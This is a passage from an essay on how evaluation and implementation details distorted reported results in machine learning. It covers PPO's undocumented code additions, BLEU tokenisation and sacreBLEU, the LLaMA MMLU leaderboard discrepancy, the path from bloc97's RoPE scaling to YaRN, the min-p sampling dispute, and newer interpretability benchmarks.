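Henderson and colleagues didn't track down which details of the code were responsible. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, did so for proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI had developed as a refinement of TRPO. Both algorithms try to keep each update small. PPO does this by maximising

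$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$

where $A$ measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With $A = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 1.2 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. Many researchers credited this clipping for PPO's better scores.

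OpenAI's program also contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, it rescaled the rewards, clipped the observations, and lowered the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues ran both algorithms with and without such additions and trained at least 80 agents for each figure.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with additions | PPO without additions | PPO |
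|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison sets the first column against the last, and PPO scores higher every time. On Walker2d it leads by 501 points, but PPO without the additions is 56 points behind TRPO. On Humanoid PPO leads by 220 points, but it is 224 behind when TRPO has the additions too. Engstrom and colleagues also tested a version of PPO with no clipping and a tuned set of additions. They write that it often matches PPO, and it does on Humanoid (831 against PPO's 806) but not on Walker2d (2,867 against PPO's 3,292).

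Reference implementations were part of the response to the reproducibility crisis. *Catalyst.RL* (2019) describes many codebases released to fight it, among them Dopamine. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) examined more of the details that vary between programs. CleanRL, published in 2022, puts each algorithm in a single file so that a reader can see every addition. The problem hasn't gone away. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (October 2025) still cites both CleanRL and Henderson and colleagues.

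### Translation scores

Machine translation has had a dominant score since 2002. BLEU compares a system's output with a human reference translation:

$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $w_n$ is a weight, and BP is a penalty for translations that are too short.

The score depends on what counts as a word. Suppose the output is "a rich-text editor" and the reference is "a rich-text file". If "rich-text" is one word, two of the three words match. If the program splits it into two words, three of four match, so the score goes up even though neither text has changed.

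In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) measured how scoring choices affected the scores of real translations. One system's German-to-English output scored 31.2 with a widely used word splitter and 33.0 with the official script of the field's annual competition. Across twelve language pairs, common choices moved the score by about one point on average, more than the progress many papers reported. Post could not tell which method four of seven well-known papers had used. He found the problem partly through a mistake in an early version of his own workflow, which shifted his scores by half a point.

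His remedy was sacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference translations itself, splits them into words in one fixed way, and prints a string recording every setting. He followed the example of research on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure. Parsing researchers had compared scores safely for almost thirty years because they all used one program, evalb, with one settings file.

Not everyone used the tool properly. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), which examined 769 papers, found that in 2020 papers were still copying scores from earlier work, which were not always computed with sacreBLEU, and that many papers left out the settings string. *TensorBLEU* (October 2025) calls sacreBLEU the gold standard for published scores, although it offers a faster program for use during training.

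### MMLU and the evaluation harness

In 2023, Hugging Face ran a public leaderboard that scored open models on four tests, including MMLU, an exam with four possible answers to each question. The leaderboard used the evaluation harness, a program maintained by the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in its own paper, and complained in a discussion thread called *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*.

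Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that run the same test. The original program picks whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability. Stanford's HELM takes the model's most likely next token, whatever it is, and marks it wrong if it isn't the correct letter. The harness added up the log probabilities of every token in the answer, including both the letter and the text. This puts long answers at a disadvantage unless the program corrects for length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a five-token answer has a probability of about 0.03 and a ten-token answer about 0.001.

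| Model | Original | HELM | Harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

Falcon 40B scored higher than LLaMA 65B only in the harness. GPT-NeoX also scored above 0.25, the score expected from random guessing, in the harness, but almost exactly 0.25 in the other two programs.

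One user in the thread traced part of LLaMA's shortfall to how the harness tokenized the question and answer. A volunteer, ollmer, helped rewrite the harness's MMLU code to follow the original. The repair took weeks and ended when Hugging Face reran the models and closed the thread.

A shared program didn't end the confusion over scores. That August, *MMLU reproducibility issue* (ykoreeda, 2023) reported that the recommended version of the harness didn't reproduce the leaderboard's MMLU score, and Hugging Face explained that it processed the harness's output further. In May 2024, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Stanford CRFM, 2024) criticized companies for still reporting scores from non-standard prompts, citing Google's presentation of Gemini Ultra as an example. Stanford responded by publishing every prompt and prediction.

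By then the test had become less useful. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, models were reaching human level on MMLU, and some newer ones showed signs of having seen test questions in training. Hugging Face replaced the old tests with a harder set in June 2024. It now lists the leaderboard, which evaluated more than 11,000 models, among its archived projects, but the harness is still in use.

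### From a Reddit post to YaRN

A language model trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens usually breaks down on much longer ones. In the rotation scheme described earlier, where pair $i$ turns by $\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}$ per token, a long text takes LLaMA's slow pairs to angles they never reached in training. In 2023, the hobbyist kaiokendev and researchers at Meta independently found the same fix, which is to divide every position by $s$, the ratio of the new length limit to the old one, and fine-tune the model briefly. But this slows every pair by the same factor. With $s = 4$, the fastest pair turns by 0.25 radians between neighbouring tokens instead of 1, which makes close positions harder to tell apart.

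The Reddit user bloc97 left the positions alone and changed the base:

$b' = b \, s^{\,d/(d-2)}$

The fastest pair has $i = 0$, and any base to the power of 0 is 1, so its speed stays the same. For the slowest pair, $2i = d-2$, and the new speed is

$(b')^{-(d-2)/d} = \dfrac{b^{-(d-2)/d}}{s}$

which is the old speed divided by $s$. The pairs between them slow down by intermediate amounts. With $d = 128$ and $s = 4$, the middle pair turns about half as fast as before.

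In the post *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*, bloc97 reports deriving the formula over a lunch break and implementing it by changing three lines of code. The test measured perplexity on 40 long prompts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability a model assigns to each actual next token, so a value of 4 represents the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could repeat the test in an evening. On 3 July, airaria (2023), in *Extend context size without fine-tuning*, proposed adding position interpolation to a Chinese version of LLaMA, then switched to bloc97's method after finding that it performed better up to at least 6,000 tokens. The project merged the change two days later.

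bloc97 hadn't tried fine-tuning, for lack of time and computing power, and that was where the method turned out to be weak. A blog post by EleutherAI reports that after fine-tuning it did worse than simply dividing the positions. cebtenzzre (2023), who was adding these methods to llama.cpp, put it more strongly and wrote that it "does not converge". bloc97 posted a correction as a pull request on GitHub.

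The correction became part of YaRN, which Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, published on 31 August. The paper credits the Reddit posts and the pull request. Its contact addresses begin with "bloc" and "emozilla", the names behind those posts, so the hobbyists were almost certainly its first two authors. YaRN counts how many full turns each pair makes within the old limit $L$:

$r_i = \dfrac{L\,\theta_i}{2\pi}$

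For LLaMA, which has a limit of 2,048 tokens, YaRN keeps the speed of pairs that make more than 32 turns within that limit, slows pairs that make less than one turn by a factor of $s$, and slows the rest by an intermediate amount. The fastest pair makes 326 turns, so its speed doesn't change. The slowest makes 0.04 of a turn, so it gets the full slowdown. YaRN also sharpens the attention weights slightly as $s$ grows.

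Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B's context window from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens in 384 GPU-hours, with a perplexity of 2.37 at the new limit. Meta had used 6,400 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, which uses a version of bloc97's first formula and handles about 100,000 tokens.

Extending a model's context can weaken its other abilities, which perplexity on long documents doesn't measure. When Peng and colleagues extended the context of the first LLaMA 7B sixteenfold, its MMLU score fell from 35.7 to 30.0 per cent with YaRN and to 32.7 with bloc97's correction alone, although YaRN had the better perplexity. Dividing the positions lowered it to 25.9, about the level of guessing. The losses on Llama 2 were smaller, about two to four points for the longest versions. The paper's conclusion that YaRN has "no downsides" compared with dividing the positions is fair, but extending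 the context still lowered MMLU scores.

YaRN is still in use. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model extended from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens with YaRN, but only in the layers that attend to the whole text. This worked better than raising the base in every layer. A month later, *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) proposed another variant.

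### Min-p sampling

A sampler decides which tokens a language model may produce next, then draws one at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature flattens the probabilities as it rises, which makes the text more varied and eventually incoherent. Top-p, a standard sampler, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 0.9. Min-p keeps a token $v$ if

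$P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times P_{\max}$

where $P_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token. In one example, a sentence about rainbows ends with "dispersion of". At temperature 3, "light" has a probability of 34.4 per cent, "sunlight" 8.1 and "water" 3.4. With $p_{\text{base}} = 0.1$ the cut-off is 3.44, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain, and "light" rises to 80.9 per cent. Top-p keeps many more words and leaves "light" at 38.2.

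Hobbyists' software offered min-p before there was a paper on it, and the rainbow example comes from a hobbyist. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, then tested it on Mistral 7B. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Test and sampler | Temperature 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science), top-p | 29.0 | 25.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| GPQA, min-p | 29.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 24.6 |
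| GSM8K (school mathematics), top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

Min-p scores far higher than the other sampler at high temperatures, but both do best at the lowest temperature, where they are about equal. At temperature 3, its GPQA score is what guessing among the four options would give. ICLR accepted the paper for a talk in 2025, and its review scores were the 18th highest of all submissions.

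*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, June 2025) challenged all of the min-p paper's evidence. Human raters had scored min-p and two other samplers, but the min-p paper reported scores for only two of the three, omitting a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with the other two samplers in twelve conditions. Five comparisons favoured min-p at the usual 5 per cent level, but with twelve tests some may pass by chance. When they divided the threshold by twelve to correct for this, only one comparison remained significant.

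The critics also used about 6,000 GPU-hours to test nine models, in two versions each, on GSM8K. They tried the same number of settings for each sampler and compared the best results. According to Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and top-p was ahead on the other three. The min-p team objected that the prompts had the wrong format for most of the models. The critics had copied the format from that team's notebook, but they reran everything, and min-p came out ahead on two models.

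The paper had also claimed that more than 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, with a combined 1.1 million stars. Reviewers praised these figures, but they came from searching GitHub for "min-p", which returns a lot of unrelated code. By comparison, eight of the largest language-model projects had only 453,000 stars in total.

Nguyen and colleagues responded mainly by revising the paper. They added the missing scores, withdrew the GitHub figures and ran a new human study. According to the critics, min-p led in that study only under conditions that lowered every sampler's scores. Schaeffer also objects that the changes came after peer review had ended. Nguyen's team still defends comparing samplers at the same temperature in the benchmarks, because users commonly pick a temperature and keep it. The revised paper still reports that people preferred min-p.

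The two sides are partly answering different questions. Min-p is the better choice at temperature 2, but lowering the temperature gives better answers on these tests with either sampler, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's broader claim of superiority. Despite the dispute, *Min-K Sampling* (2026) lists min-p with top-k and top-p as a mainstream sampler, though it criticises all three for being extremely sensitive to temperature.

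### Do errors surface faster with a shared score?

People sometimes find problems in shared tools quickly, but these cases don't show that they generally do. Users caught the MMLU discrepancy and the weakness in bloc97's formula within weeks. But translation researchers had used BLEU for 16 years before Post showed how much its scores depended on how text was split into words. Researchers took about three years to measure the effects of PPO's undocumented additions, even though every paper in that field reports rewards.

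The fast cases all had a second number that should have matched the first. Meta had published LLaMA's MMLU score and the leaderboard had measured the same model on the same questions, so a gap of 15 points needed explaining. Translation papers usually reported scores for their own new systems, which nobody else had measured. In reinforcement learning, a second figure often existed, but two honestly reported runs could differ so much that a mismatch proved little. Computing time also matters, because perplexity takes minutes to measure on a small model, while the GSM8K comparison took 6,000 GPU-hours.

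This version of the explanation fits interpretability better than the original. nnterp detected the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day without a benchmark, because it checked the array against its expected shape. Although DoLa was evaluated on a common truthfulness test, peer reviewers missed its scoring error.

Shared scores can also mislead everyone who relies on them. In a swimming task that Henderson and colleagues used, an agent can collect a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing, more than PPO's average of 107. Only by watching a video can researchers tell that it isn't swimming. The Mellum 2 team found that a prompt-formatting fault had lowered some of its long-context scores throughout the extension stage, so the team trusts those scores only for ranking its own variants. The GitHub count for min-p was also a kind of score, and it impressed reviewers more than it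 should have.

All of this evidence is biased, because we know only about the errors that somebody found. Publication dates also overstate the delay. Before the min-p critique began, a doctoral student had spent three months trying to improve on the method and had come to suspect that all samplers were roughly the same.

### SAEBench and MIB

Interpretability researchers now have some shared benchmarks of their own. *SAEBench* (2025) evaluates sparse autoencoders on a range of tasks and shows the results on Neuronpedia. One test trains a classifier to recognise a concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession, from only $k$ features. If the classifier works with a very small $k$, the autoencoder has captured the concept in a few features instead of spreading it over many. *MIB* (2025), released a month later, compares a wider range of methods. Its results support attribution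 methods but cast doubt on sparse autoencoders as a way to isolate variables that researchers already know a model uses. The finding on autoencoders agrees with Google DeepMind's negative results on using them to detect harmful prompts.

Researchers are already scrutinizing these benchmarks, whereas BLEU was in use for 16 years before it received similar scrutiny. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits SAEBench's metrics, which it calls proxies for whether features match meaningful concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that benchmarks based on real language models are too noisy to tell whether a new design is an improvement. They generate artificial activations from features they chose, so they can check directly which ones an autoencoder finds. One type, the matching pursuit autoencoder, reconstructed the activations more accurately without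 learning the true features, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction accuracy would have picked the wrong design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that an autoencoder that passes on artificial data may still fail on a real model, though one that fails on artificial data is unlikely to work on a real model.

SAEBench's published results for particular autoencoders may be its most useful feature for finding bugs. Someone who has just updated a library could rerun one test on a public autoencoder and check whether the result matches the published one. This wouldn't expose a fault that was already in the benchmark's code, but it would give interpretability researchers a number to compare with, as LLaMA's users had in 2023.

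| Field | Where the change began | Score that could test it | Who checked | Time until a public correction | Practice in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Undocumented additions in public code | Total reward, very noisy | Academic researchers | 2 to 3 years | Reference implementations; the gap between theory and code remains a research topic |
| Translation | Each team's own word splitting | BLEU | A researcher who had made the mistake | 16 years | sacreBLEU is the standard for published scores |
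| Knowledge tests | Separate programs for MMLU | Accuracy, with a published figure for the same model | Leaderboard users and volunteers | Weeks | The harness is in use; the leaderboard is archived |
| Longer context | A Reddit post | Perplexity, quick to compute | Hobbyists, then the method's inventors | About 2 months to YaRN | New models still use YaRN |
| Text sampling | Hobbyists' software | Benchmarks and human ratings | Academic critics | 11 months after the paper | Min-p is widely available; its advantage is disputed |
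| Interpretability | Library defaults, forks, laboratory releases and blog posts | Few before 2025; now SAEBench and MIB | Library users, maintainers and outside replicators | One day with an automatic check; often unknown without one | Loading checks and comparisons with the original model; benchmarks still under test |
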